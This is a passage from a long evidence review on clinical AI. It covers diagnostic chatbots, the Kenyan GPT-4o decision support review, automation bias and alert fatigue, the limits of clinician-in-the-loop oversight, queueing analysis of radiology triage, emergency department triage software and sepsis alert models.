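Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and models have improved a lot since then. More medical knowledge may not help much by itself, because the 2024 models already named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when given all the facts. The researchers respond in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain.

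Much of the recent evidence comes from tests without users, so it can't settle whether people use a model's good advice and catch its errors. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three models on patients' questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 did best, but all three sometimes underestimated urgency and made major safety errors, particularly in acute cases. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), which had no human participants either, argues that a test's setup also affects how often a chatbot seems to misjudge urgency.

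In a study by Breda and colleagues at Google, 13,917 real users described their own symptoms to a chatbot in the Fitbit app between June 2025 and April 2026. The researchers randomly assigned them to five versions of the same model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. One version let the user steer the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do, and the other four asked for more information before giving their final list of possible diagnoses. They then checked whether the model's top five diagnoses included the one the participant reported getting from a healthcare provider.

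The interviewing versions were on average 27.6% more accurate. Versions that followed the standard questions taught in medical school reached 77.5%, and versions that chose their own questions reached 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. All five used the same underlying model, so the improvement came from changing who leads the conversation. Ordinary chatbots have a lot of room to ask more questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), one asked no questions in 90.1% of its first replies, compared with 4.2% for a version designed to ask.

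This partly solves the problem of missing facts, but Breda and colleagues scored the model's list, not what people concluded from it. Participants in the UK experiment often received a correct suggestion and discarded it, and a better interview might not change that. Only 1,228 of the Fitbit users reported a diagnosis from a provider, so the accuracy figures also exclude most participants, including anyone who stayed home when they should have seen a doctor.

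### What clinicians did with advice in Kenya

People with medical training may be better at picking out the right suggestion. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% of the time for those without one. For a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3% and zero. Qualified doctors don't always gain as much. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which physicians with a language model diagnosed only marginally better than those without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

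Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) studied real consultations in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, the Kenyan review that Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite. Penda Health, a private network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, had added a button to its record system that sent a visit's notes to GPT-4o and returned advice. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who are not physicians but can diagnose and prescribe independently. For 1,469 visits from July to September 2024, a panel of Kenyan physicians compared the notes from before the advice with the final ones.

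The advice was usually sound, and 99% of it agreed with local guidelines, but clinicians changed nothing in response to it in 62% of visits. In 420 visits, they went ahead with a plan that the reviewers thought could harm the patient. The model had given helpful advice in 362 of those visits.

Actively harmful advice reached the final notes in 67 of the 115 visits where the model gave it. Clinicians appear to have adopted it fully in 25 of those 67 visits and partly in 42. They did not act on it in the other 48 visits, so they fully caught 42% of these errors. Most of the harmful advice involved an unsuitable medicine or omitted an important possible diagnosis. Follow-up reviews found no patient harmed as a result.

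The tool also helped clinicians correct their own mistakes. It removed an existing risk in 67 visits and reduced one in 51, for a total of 118. The success rate depends on how many initial notes contained a risk, and the paper has two counts. Reviewers identified safety concerns in the initial notes of 547 visits when the form asked about them directly, but their answers to a later question, about whether the advice had reduced an existing risk, imply that there were 666. The rate is 22% with the lower count and 18% with the higher one. It is roughly 25% if we count only visits in which the model gave helpful advice about the risk.

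By any of these measures, clinicians seem far more likely to follow harmful advice (58%) than advice that makes the patient safer. Agweyu and colleagues draw this conclusion, but I am cautious about the size of the gap.

A clinician has to change the plan to remove a risk, but harmful advice can reach the final notes without any change if the model endorsed a mistake the clinician had already written down. A clinician who ignored the model could then count as having adopted its advice. When the researchers audited the 37 pieces of advice with the most serious ratings, they found that many were judgement calls and most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment from the initial notes. A general reluctance to edit notes would partly explain both figures.

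The review has no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients were better off overall. The later randomised trial in Kenya was designed to address that question. The review also covers only the longest of the tool's four kinds of advice. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians had largely stopped using this kind by September 2024. They chose it alone in under 9% of the visits in which they used the tool, and a one-paragraph summary in 58%. Clinicians might be more likely to act on short advice, whether it is good or bad.

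Obong'o and colleagues also found that clinicians liked the tool. The clinicians rated 31% of its responses, and 99.5% of those ratings were positive. The physicians on the review panel judged about 8% of the responses they read to be harmful. The two figures cover different months and kinds of advice, but a clinic that relied on its staff's ratings to find harmful advice would have missed most of it.

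Clinicians mostly pressed the button when a case was difficult or unclear. That saves time, but a clinician who is confidently wrong has no reason to ask for advice. Obong'o and colleagues therefore suggest looking for alternatives to tools that give advice only on request. Automatic advice would reach more clinicians who are confidently wrong, but it would also interrupt many who don't need it.

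### Automation bias

An experiment can show whether clinicians would have made the same mistakes without the model, which clinic records can't, because the researchers control which advice is wrong. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians decided whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term narrowing of the airways. Some cases came with predictions from a standard model and others with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations of the predictions.

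Standard predictions with explanations raised clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 percentage points compared with working without AI. Biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points, and Jabbour and colleagues found that explanations did not significantly protect against this. The clinicians showed automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. If these effects carried over to a real ward, staff would be more accurate without the model once it gave biased predictions for more than about 28% of patients.

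The experiment ran in 2022 and early 2023, and models and explanations have both changed since. Newer experiments, such as those by Shi and colleagues in 2026, still give little reason to think people have become good at catching errors.

Explanations of a model's advice often help less than their designers hope, even when the advice is good. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction. Adding a map of the image regions that influenced the prediction raised accuracy to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement. Only eight of the studies in the review had a low risk of bias, and some of those measured trust or understanding instead of accuracy. If an explanation makes doctors trust a model more even when it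 is wrong, they will catch fewer of its errors.

A hospital could measure how often its own staff catch bad advice by mixing good and bad advice in a simulation. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* describes a fairly realistic way to do this. Physicians assessed six simulated intensive care patients with sepsis, using charts and a mannequin, while an experimenter played the bedside nurse. They then prescribed fluids and drugs to raise blood pressure for the next hour. Before the experiment, the researchers asked other doctors to judge which treatment recommendations were safe, and 93% of their answers matched what the researchers had intended. Without a check like this, an evaluator may record a reasonable difference of opinion as a failure to catch an error.

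### Alert fatigue

Staff who see too many alerts may start ignoring good ones. *Computer-aided colonoscopy alert fatigue and its effect on adenoma detection* (Huang, Michal and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in 1,700 colonoscopies at a Montreal hospital. In 880 of them, software marked possible growths on the screen while the doctor examined the bowel. The researchers compared how often doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can develop into cancer, at different times of day.

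| | First three procedures of the day | Fourth to seventh |
|---|---|---|
| With the software | 49.9% | 39.9% |
| Without the software | 39.4% | 40.9% |

The software seemed to help a lot early in the day and not at all later. Tiredness doesn't easily explain this, because doctors working without the software found adenomas just as often in later procedures. Huang and colleagues suggest that doctors had become less responsive to the alerts, but they did not measure how often doctors ignored one. The data also came from routine practice, so the patients who had software-assisted procedures late in the day may have differed from the others.

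If the explanation is right, the average result of a trial depends partly on how many procedures each doctor does in a day. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* cites a combined analysis of 28 randomised trials with 23,861 patients, in which AI assistance increased adenoma detection by 20%. A hospital where doctors do many procedures a day might get a much smaller increase from the same software. It could check this without new data by analysing its results according to the order in which procedures were done.

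Alert fatigue and automation bias need different remedies. Fewer alerts might help a doctor who has stopped looking at them, but would do little for one who accepts every alert without question. If a hospital tells its staff to be more sceptical, they may catch more of the model's errors but also reject more of its good advice, so the hospital needs to measure both.

### Is a clinician in the loop a real safeguard?

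The usual response to concerns about a model's errors is to keep a "human in the loop", a clinician who reviews each output before it affects care. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend this, but describes it as a flawed solution that shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors.

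In their example, a doctor sees a lump in a patient's thyroid on an ultrasound scan and judges it a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as probably cancer. Accepting the flag could lead to an unnecessary biopsy. Rejecting it means writing a justification and reassuring the patient, and if the tool was right, the patient suffers a delayed diagnosis and the doctor may be liable. The doctor is formally free to disagree, but agreeing is much easier.

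Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, call this kind of oversight "symbolic reassurance". They argue that clinicians work under too many constraints to question outputs properly, and that a single reviewer will miss harms that fall on particular groups of patients. A doctor who sees one patient at a time could agree with every score and never notice that the model underestimates risk in, say, older women from one ethnic minority, because the pattern is only visible across hundreds of patients.

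Clinicians may also overlook what a model leaves out. *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation* discusses software that listens to a consultation and drafts the notes. The clinician is responsible for correcting the draft, but a missing symptom is hard to spot in text that reads well. The legal scholar W. Nicholson Price II, whose work appears in The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), also thinks current oversight relies too heavily on individual clinicians.

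Some people would go further and remove the clinician from certain decisions. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports the argument that AI alone could outperform both doctors and doctors using AI. It also cites a survey in which 99% of physicians wanted to keep final authority over AI recommendations, though this doesn't show whether their oversight works. The argument for removing doctors depends heavily on tests with prepared cases. In a clinic, the doctor also examines the patient and takes the history, so removing the doctor could leave the model with worse information.

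The best reply to the critics is that oversight can work if hospitals create the right conditions. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a 2026 commentary in which van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen argue that clinicians need knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical ability to intervene. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to plan for these conditions from the purchase of a system until its retirement, rather than rely on individual vigilance for safety.

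In the thyroid example, the doctor knows enough to disagree and can physically cancel the biopsy, but has too little time and only nominal authority. A hospital could help by making disagreement as quick to record as agreement, and by arranging for a colleague to give a second opinion. It could also state in its policy that it supports doctors who reject a flag for a documented reason.

*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* adds that clinicians must be able to proceed safely when the system is unavailable. The review also argues that it is unfair to hold one doctor fully responsible for a system if that doctor cannot inspect the training data or notice a gradual change in performance. Developers and hospitals have to inspect the data and monitor performance.

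*The EU AI Act*, a guide for healthcare facilities, explains that European law already requires hospitals to appoint qualified people to supervise each high-risk system, with the authority and technical means to adapt it or switch it off. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* warns that formal human involvement may not be enough if clinicians routinely defer to the AI. The guide recommends "explainability dashboards" to counter automation bias, but given what Jabbour and colleagues found, a hospital should check that such a dashboard helps its staff catch errors.

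The four conditions are a proposal, and meeting some of them may not be enough. In the Kenyan clinics, clinicians had full authority over their decisions, could easily ignore the advice, and had received training on the tool's limitations, yet harmful advice still reached the final notes in 58% of the visits in which the model gave it. The conditions also help little when a model misses a patient and raises no alert, so a hospital still needs a separate check, such as regularly measuring every patient's vital signs.

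### Holding back doubtful advice

Another approach is to stop the model from giving advice that is likely to be wrong, so that staff have fewer errors to catch. For example, COMPOSER, the San Diego sepsis model, gives no score when a patient's data differ too much from its training data. *Beyond Benchmarks* proposes a more general scheme, in which a hospital would reject outputs that are probably wrong, accept those that are almost certainly right, and use its clinicians' time on the borderline cases.

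*AI-clinician collaboration via disagreement prediction* tested a related idea on past records from one institution. The researchers used additional models to predict whether a radiologist would disagree with the diagnostic model and whether the disagreement would matter clinically, then used these predictions to decide when and how to show the diagnostic model's output. This added little to the radiologists' workload and in some versions slightly reduced it. The researchers also expected reports to become more accurate, but they couldn't test this because they had no independent record of the correct diagnoses. Disagreement also doesn't reveal every error, because a radiologist and a model can agree and both be wrong.

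The benefit of sending uncertain cases to a person depends on how accurately that person judges them. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) estimated the benefit of human review by assuming that reviewers are always right. The paper describes this estimate as an upper limit, since the cases sent for review are more ambiguous than average.

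A reviewer's mistakes can cancel most of the benefit of review. Suppose a model sorts 1,000 patient messages by urgency and gets 100 wrong. It sends a nurse the 200 messages it is least certain about, which include 60 of the errors. If the nurse makes no mistakes, only the 40 errors among the other 800 messages remain. But if the nurse gets a quarter of the 200 wrong, the total is 90 errors, and the hospital has paid for 200 reviews to reduce errors by ten.

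A filter like this also misses errors that the model makes with high confidence. A model with a systematic bias may report the same confidence for the patients it gets wrong as for those it gets right, so nobody would review those errors. To find them, the hospital also has to send a random sample of confident outputs to a clinician.

Staff also need to know when the system has withheld an output. If the screen stays blank, a nurse may assume the patient is at low risk. Karraz and Shahin worry about this kind of omission trust. A message saying the model could not assess the patient would avoid this confusion, as long as it doesn't appear so often that staff learn to ignore it.

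## When does AI triage get urgent patients seen sooner?

AI can help patients by getting them to a doctor sooner, even if it doesn't change any diagnosis. In radiology, triage software checks each new scan for signs of a condition such as a blood clot in the lungs. If it finds any, it marks the scan on the radiologist's reading list or moves it towards the top. The radiologist still reads every scan at the same speed, so other patients wait longer when flagged patients are moved ahead. Hospitals can also use AI to decide how many people read a scan, as in the Swedish MASAI trial of mammograms, but the main aim of that is to save staff time.

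### How the queue determines the saving

A flag makes no difference if the reading list is empty, because the radiologist would open the scan immediately anyway. Suppose one radiologist can read an average of ten scans an hour, and an average of eight arrive. The radiologist is busy 80% of the time, but a queue still forms because scans arrive at random, sometimes in bunches.

Without AI, the radiologist reads scans in order of arrival. A new scan first waits for the one on the screen. There is an 80% chance that the radiologist is reading something, and on average it will take another six minutes, so this part of the wait averages 4.8 minutes. The new scan then waits for everything already in line. The average number in line equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average wait, W, so reading those scans takes 0.8 × W. This gives an equation:

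W = 4.8 + 0.8 × W, so W = 24 minutes

Now suppose a model flags 15% of scans, and the radiologist finishes the current scan before turning to the oldest flagged one. Reading flagged scans takes up 12% of the radiologist's time (15% of 80%). A flagged scan waits only for the scan on the screen and for other flagged scans ahead of it:

F = 4.8 + 0.12 × F, so F = 5.5 minutes

An unflagged scan waits for the scan on the screen, for all the flagged and unflagged scans ahead of it, and for any flagged scans that arrive in the meantime and jump the queue:

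U = 4.8 + 0.12 × F + 0.68 × U + 0.12 × U, so U = 27.3 minutes

If the model's sensitivity is 90%, nine in ten patients with the condition wait 5.5 minutes and the tenth waits 27.3 minutes. Their average wait is 7.6 minutes, about 16 minutes less than without AI. The average for all patients is still 24 minutes.

The same model is worth far less in a quiet clinic and far more in a very busy one:

| Scans arriving per hour | Wait without AI | Flagged | Not flagged | Average saving for patients with the condition |
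|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.0 min | 2.6 min | 4.3 min | 1.3 min |
| 8 | 24.0 min | 5.5 min | 27.3 min | 16.4 min |
| 9 | 54.0 min | 6.2 min | 62.4 min | 42.1 min |

These equations reduce to a single formula for the average saving:

saving = W × b × (s − p) / (1 − p × b)

W is the wait without AI, b is the share of time the radiologist is busy, s is the model's sensitivity, and p is the share of all scans it flags. If the model flags patients with the condition at the same rate as everyone else, s equals p and the model saves those patients no time.

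With eight arrivals an hour, raising sensitivity from 90% to 100% would increase the time saved by only about two minutes, if the model still flagged 15% of scans. One more arrival an hour would increase the time saved by 26 minutes. A second radiologist would cut the average wait for everyone to about one minute, so the AI could save almost no time.

False alarms only slightly reduce the average time saved. If the model flagged 40% of scans, still with 90% sensitivity, patients with the condition would save an average of 14 minutes instead of 16. But the patients it missed would be much worse off, because they would wait 35 minutes.

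The calculation assumes that scans arrive independently at a steady average rate, and that reading times follow an exponential distribution, with many short readings and a few long ones. It also assumes that all types of scan take the same time to read on average, that the radiologist takes no breaks and always follows the flags, and that the AI's result arrives together with the scan. Most of these assumptions don't hold in real departments, where scans may pile up in the morning, for example.

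Radiologists may also stop reading one scan to open a flagged one. In the example with eight arrivals an hour, this would increase the saving from 16 to about 20 minutes. Thompson, Levine and colleagues at the FDA analysed this kind of interruption in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (2023). For one radiologist taking ten minutes per reading, they estimated a saving of about two minutes in a quiet clinic, where the radiologist is busy 30% of the time, and about an hour in a clinic where the radiologist is busy 80% of the time. The larger figure must be too high, because the average wait in the busier clinic would be only 40 minutes without AI. The standard formulas for interruptions give savings of about three minutes in the quiet clinic and 36 minutes in the busier one.

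### Lung scans in Chicago

*Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this kind of analysis can predict what happens in a real hospital. The study used CT scans of patients at the University of Chicago with a suspected pulmonary embolism, a clot in an artery of the lungs. The hospital had introduced Aidoc's BriefCase program, which had a reported sensitivity of 90.6% and specificity of 89.9%. The researchers compared 4,694 scans from before the launch with 6,558 from after it. For patients who had an embolism, they measured the time from the end of the scan to the first report.

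They also used QuCAD, a simulation program developed at the FDA, to predict the time saved. Its inputs include the arrival rate of scans, reading times, the number of radiologists, the frequency of the disease and the accuracy of the AI.

| | Before AI | With AI | Observed saving (95% confidence interval) | Predicted saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work hours | 68.9 min | 46.7 min | 22.2 min (5.9 to 38.6) | 29.6 min |
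| Nights, weekends and holidays | 44.8 min | 42.0 min | 2.8 min (−11.1 to 16.7) | 2.1 min |

The radiologists received a new scan of any type every 2.17 minutes during work hours and every 3.19 minutes at other times. An average reading took about six minutes. These figures imply that the three radiologists were busy about 95% of the time during work hours and 64% of the time otherwise, so a flagged scan could move ahead of many more waiting scans during work hours.

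The other patients probably lost very little time, because the simulation's inputs imply that the AI flagged about 0.5% of the whole list. Most of the scans on the list were of types that BriefCase does not analyse, such as chest X-rays, and only about one scan in 300 showed an embolism.

The predicted time saving depended heavily on staffing. It fell almost to zero with a fourth radiologist during work hours, and rose to nearly an hour with one fewer radiologist at night and slightly fewer scans. A hospital could therefore lose nearly all of a product's benefit by hiring one more radiologist, even though the AI is as accurate as before.

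This sensitivity to staffing also makes the match between prediction and observation less impressive. The hospital's records did not show how many radiologists were available at any moment. Radiologists told the researchers that three or four were usually on site, and the predictions in the table assume three. If the researchers had assumed four, the prediction for work hours would have been well below the observed value.

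The observed time savings are also uncertain. Thompson and colleagues had to exclude 5,327 of the original 16,579 scans because the scan's end time, which staff entered by hand, was later than the report time. The period with AI began around December 2019, so it almost entirely overlapped with the COVID-19 pandemic, when much else in the hospital changed. It would help to know whether reports on scans without an embolism also became faster. The 19-minute difference between the time saved during work hours and at other times could be due to chance.

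Still, differences in workload could plausibly explain why earlier studies disagree. Thompson and colleagues cite one study that found a statistically significant saving of 12 minutes for the same kind of scan, and two that found savings of seven and eight minutes, which could have been due to chance. Results also conflict for clots that radiologists find on scans done for other reasons. Nobody has measured arrival rates and staffing at all of these hospitals to see whether they account for the differences.

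The simulation also shows why a hospital should not keep lowering the threshold until the AI catches every embolism. As the threshold falls, the time saved first rises because the AI flags more patients with clots, then levels off and declines as false alarms fill the front of the queue. If the AI flags every scan, the queue keeps its original order and no patient with an embolism saves any time.

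### When the delay is somewhere else

Moving a scan up the reading list helps only if much of a patient's wait is for the scan to be read. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* reports a randomised trial of 93,326 chest X-rays requested by primary care clinicians. The AI ran throughout the trial, but its findings changed the reading order only on randomly chosen days. On those days, X-rays with findings suspicious of lung cancer went for immediate reporting, according to *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS*.

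The median time from X-ray to CT scan was 53 days both with and without prioritisation. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with prioritisation and 46 days without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The confidence interval for the time to CT rules out an average improvement of more than about 7%, so the trial was large enough to detect a substantial benefit.

Patients probably spent most of those seven weeks waiting for something other than the X-ray report, such as a referral or a CT appointment. Before buying triage software, a hospital can measure how long its own patients spend at each step. If reporting takes one day out of 50, even an instant report would barely change the total.

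### Patients who wait longer

In Chicago, the AI flagged so few scans that it hardly delayed anyone. That changes when several programs flag a large share of the same list. In *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) extended QuCAD to simulate this. They note that the FDA has cleared more than 87 triage products, most of which look for a single condition.

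The main example covers three brain conditions. A large vessel occlusion is a stroke in which a clot blocks a major artery. A subdural haemorrhage is bleeding beneath the brain's outer covering, and a subarachnoid haemorrhage is bleeding around the brain, closer to its surface. The simulated hospital has AI for blocked arteries and subdural bleeding, but not for subarachnoid bleeding. One radiologist reads all the scans, taking 30 minutes for each.

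If the radiologist is busy 80% of the time, the average wait without AI is two hours. Putting the simulation's inputs into the formula above gives the following changes for a radiologist who finishes each scan before starting another:

| Condition | Share of patients flagged | Average change in wait |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked artery | 92% | 82 min shorter |
| Subdural bleeding | 94% | 83 min shorter |
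| Subarachnoid bleeding | 7% | 19 min longer |
| All patients | 23% | none |

AI triage shortens the wait for any group of patients it flags more often than average and lengthens the wait for any group it flags less often. For example, a program that looks for subdural bleeding moves patients with subarachnoid bleeding up the queue only when it flags them by mistake.

In this example, Mastrianni and colleagues ranked subarachnoid bleeding as more urgent than subdural bleeding, but patients with subarachnoid bleeding waited longer because the hospital had no software for it. The order of the list therefore depended partly on which products the hospital had bought.

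The hospital can treat all AI flags equally or rank them by urgency. Ranking them saved more time than treating them equally for patients with blocked arteries, and slightly less for those with subdural bleeding. It made almost no difference for patients with subarachnoid bleeding, who were usually at the back of the queue either way.

The programs also affect one another. When the program for subdural bleeding raised more false alarms, it accidentally flagged more patients with subarachnoid bleeding, and eventually they were seen sooner instead of later. When the program for blocked arteries flagged nobody but the other program kept working, patients with blocked arteries waited longer than they would have with no AI. The same can happen when a hospital uses several programs and one stops working without anyone noticing.

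A good average can hide longer waits for the patients whom the AI misses. In the example, patients with a blocked artery wait 82 minutes less on average, but the 8% whom the AI misses wait 27 minutes longer than they would without it. That average also excludes patients with other urgent conditions, so a hospital should measure the waits of both groups separately. It could also limit how long an unflagged scan may wait, although flagged patients would then save less time.

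These delays are predictions, and Mastrianni and colleagues acknowledge that no hospital has yet confirmed them. They assumed the mix of scan types because they could not find data on it, and their ranking of the three conditions was hypothetical. In practice, a doctor who is worried about a patient can phone the radiologist and ask for an immediate reading, which would protect some patients with subarachnoid hemorrhage, especially those who look very ill.

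### Helping nurses sort patients in emergency departments

In an emergency department, a nurse usually decides how urgently each new patient needs care. Taylor and colleagues evaluated software that supports this decision at three departments in one US health system. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, by Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, later used the same data to estimate the software's financial effects.

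The software uses the patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, active medical problems and means of arrival to predict three risks: needing critical care or dying in hospital, needing emergency surgery within 12 hours of leaving the department, and being admitted to hospital. It converts these risks into a recommended triage level from 1, the most urgent, to 5. A high risk of critical care or surgery leads to level 1 or 2; otherwise, the chance of admission decides between 3, 4 and 5. The nurse sees the recommendation and a short explanation within seconds, and can choose a different level.

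The departments introduced the software at different times between May 2021 and April 2023. The researchers compared the 180 days before each launch with the 180 days after. The share of patients whom nurses placed in levels 4 and 5 rose from 23.9% to 35.4%, while the share in level 3 fell from 48.8% to 39.7%. The median stay in the department fell from 311 to 292 minutes. After adjusting for other factors, the researchers attributed 15.6 minutes of that drop to the software.

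Most of this benefit may have gone to non-urgent patients. Patients in levels 4 and 5 can often go to a fast-track area and be treated without a bed, whereas level 3 patients typically wait longest. The number of patients in levels 1 and 2 hardly changed, at about 22,700 in each period. The median length of stay covers all patients, so it doesn't show whether the sickest saw a doctor sooner. Those patients may have gained indirectly if the fast track freed beds and staff.

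The change in levels also doesn't show that the nurses became more accurate. To find out, an evaluator has to follow the additional patients in levels 4 and 5 and count how many later needed critical care or emergency surgery. If that number rose, triage became less safe even though stays got shorter.

The comparison has no control group, so other changes could explain part of the result. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, a review by Ashour, Sami and colleagues (2026), judged a similar before-and-after study of AI triage to have a serious risk of bias for this reason. The launches took place while hospitals were recovering from the pandemic, and staffing, infections and the mix of patients may have changed.

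Levin and colleagues report that the departments completed 9.6% more visits after the launch, and they credit the software with making room for them. But the number of patients who left before staff had decided on their care was almost the same in both periods, at 1,940 and 1,985. Nearly all of the increase came from more people arriving, which a triage tool is unlikely to have caused. More arrivals would normally lengthen stays, so the shorter stays are encouraging. The hospitals' additional $15.4 million in revenue accompanied the increase in visits, but was not necessarily due to the software. Three of the paper's eight authors, including Levin, work for Danaher, a medical technology company.

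A randomised trial could deal with many of these problems. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) describes one in which 18,000 adults at an Istanbul hospital went through either an AI-supported system or one of two standard triage scales. The odds of dying in the department were 61% lower with AI than with one of those scales, the Manchester Triage System. Seeing patients in a better order would not be expected to reduce deaths nearly that much, so other hospitals should try to reproduce the result before anyone relies on it.

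### Observed accuracy and projected benefits

The review by Ashour and colleagues covers 27 studies of digital triage, but most of its evidence on AI concerns the accuracy of predictions. Four studies of adults, published between 2018 and 2021, measured how well a model could identify patients who would need critical care or deteriorate. Their combined AUROC was 0.874. In each study, the model ranked patients better than conventional triage did:

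| Study | AI model's AUROC | Conventional triage's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.894 | 0.797 |
| B | 0.860 | 0.740 |
| C | 0.876 | 0.768 |
| D | 0.861 | 0.796 |

This is consistent evidence that the models can rank patients by risk, though the results may not carry over fully to new hospitals. The reviewers estimate that a model's AUROC in a new setting could be from 0.803 to 0.922. They judged only one of the 14 prediction model studies in the wider review to have a low risk of bias. A high AUROC also doesn't show how long patients would wait.

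The review reports that some departments cut the time to a clinical assessment by 15% to 40% through tele-triage, in which clinicians assess patients remotely. These reductions are therefore not evidence that AI predictions make care faster.

Ashour and colleagues estimated that, for every 10,000 emergency visits, AI triage could lead to 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses and 45 to 120 more false alarms that staff would escalate. They calculated these illustrative figures from the sensitivity and specificity reported in a few studies, rather than observing the changes in patients. Where a study did not report how common critical illness was, they typically assumed 5% to 10% of visits.

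If 5% of visits involve a critical illness, preventing 12 to 38 misses per 10,000 visits would require sensitivity to rise by 2.4 to 7.6 percentage points. The additional false alarms would lower specificity by about 0.5 to 1.3 points. With twice as many critically ill patients, the same gain in sensitivity would prevent twice as many misses. A hospital making such a projection should therefore start with its own patients and threshold.

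The calculation also treats the model's answer as the triage decision, although nurses in the departments that Taylor and colleagues studied could reject it.

At a department with about 170 visits a day, roughly the average for those three departments after the launch, the projection amounts to one or two extra escalations a day and one fewer missed critical illness every two to five days. That looks like a good trade, but the reviewers assume that every extra escalation creates the same amount of work, and a false alarm creates far more when every bed is full.

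## Do AI alerts lead to better care?

Triage software reorders work that staff would do anyway, whereas an alert adds work, often for a patient nobody was worried about. An alert helps only if someone sees it, takes it seriously and gets treatment started sooner as a result. Most of the evidence concerns sepsis. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, this is because septic patients need urgent treatment and hospitals already record how quickly they get antibiotics.

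### One alert, from score to treatment

Suppose a blood test at 2:10 p.m. shows the first sign of sepsis in a patient at one of the San Diego emergency departments. COMPOSER doesn't use the result until its next hourly score, at 3:00. That score exceeds the threshold, but no nurse opens the chart and sees the alert until 3:25. The nurse replies to the alert that they will notify the doctor, then sends a message. The doctor, who may be treating 15 or 20 patients, reads it at 3:40 and orders antibiotics at 4:00.

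When Shashikumar and colleagues tested COMPOSER on past emergency department records, its alarms came a median of 2.1 hours before the first order for antibiotics. If that holds for this patient, the doctor would have ordered antibiotics at about 5:06 without the alert, so the alert saves just over an hour. For a quarter of patients, the alarm came no more than 48 minutes before the order, so an alert that takes an hour to produce an order would not help them.

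The process can also break down completely at any step:

| Step | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Score | A test result is late or missing, or the patient is unlike those in the training data |
| Threshold | It is too high, so no alert appears, or so low that false alerts bury the real ones |
| Recipient | Nobody opens the chart, or the alert goes to someone who can't act on it |
| Acknowledgement | The nurse closes the alert or wrongly replies that there is no infection |
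| Escalation | The doctor doesn't see the message, or disagrees with it |
| Treatment | The antibiotics arrive late, don't suit the infection or go to a patient who has none |

Acknowledging an alert can make a later failure harder to notice. Boussina and colleagues report that the reply "will notify MD immediately" silences the San Diego alert for 12 hours. This spares a nurse who has already passed on the message from repeated alerts, but if the doctor never reads it, no reminder will appear until 3:25 the next morning. A hospital could avoid this by silencing the alert only after the doctor has responded.

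### Epic's two sepsis models

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals installed it, but it often did badly when outsiders tested it. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* cites an independent validation that found a sensitivity of 33% and a PPV of 12%. In *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, Amusa, Okunola and colleagues (2026) report that the model flagged 18% of all hospitalised patients but detected only 7% of undertreated sepsis cases.

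The alarms also came late. In the emergency department Shashikumar and colleagues studied, Epic's alarm came a median of six minutes before doctors suspected an infection. One likely reason is that the model used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor had already prescribed them.

Version 2, released in 2022, combines many small decision trees, and a hospital can tune it to its own past patients. All four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied had done this. Version 2 was more accurate than version 1 at every site, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. At a sensitivity of 60%, its PPV was 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for version 1. More than 100 organisations were still using version 1 in August 2025.

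| Health system | Score that gives 60% sensitivity | AUROC | PPV, by hospital visit | Flags per correct flag, sepsis within 4 hours | Flags per correct flag, sepsis at any time in the stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 14 | 0.82 | 13% | 69 | 8 |
| Portland | 29 | 0.85 | 26% | 60 | 4 |
| Atlanta | 37 | 0.90 | 25% | 24 | 7 |
| Cleveland | 35 | 0.92 | 20% | 43 | 4 |

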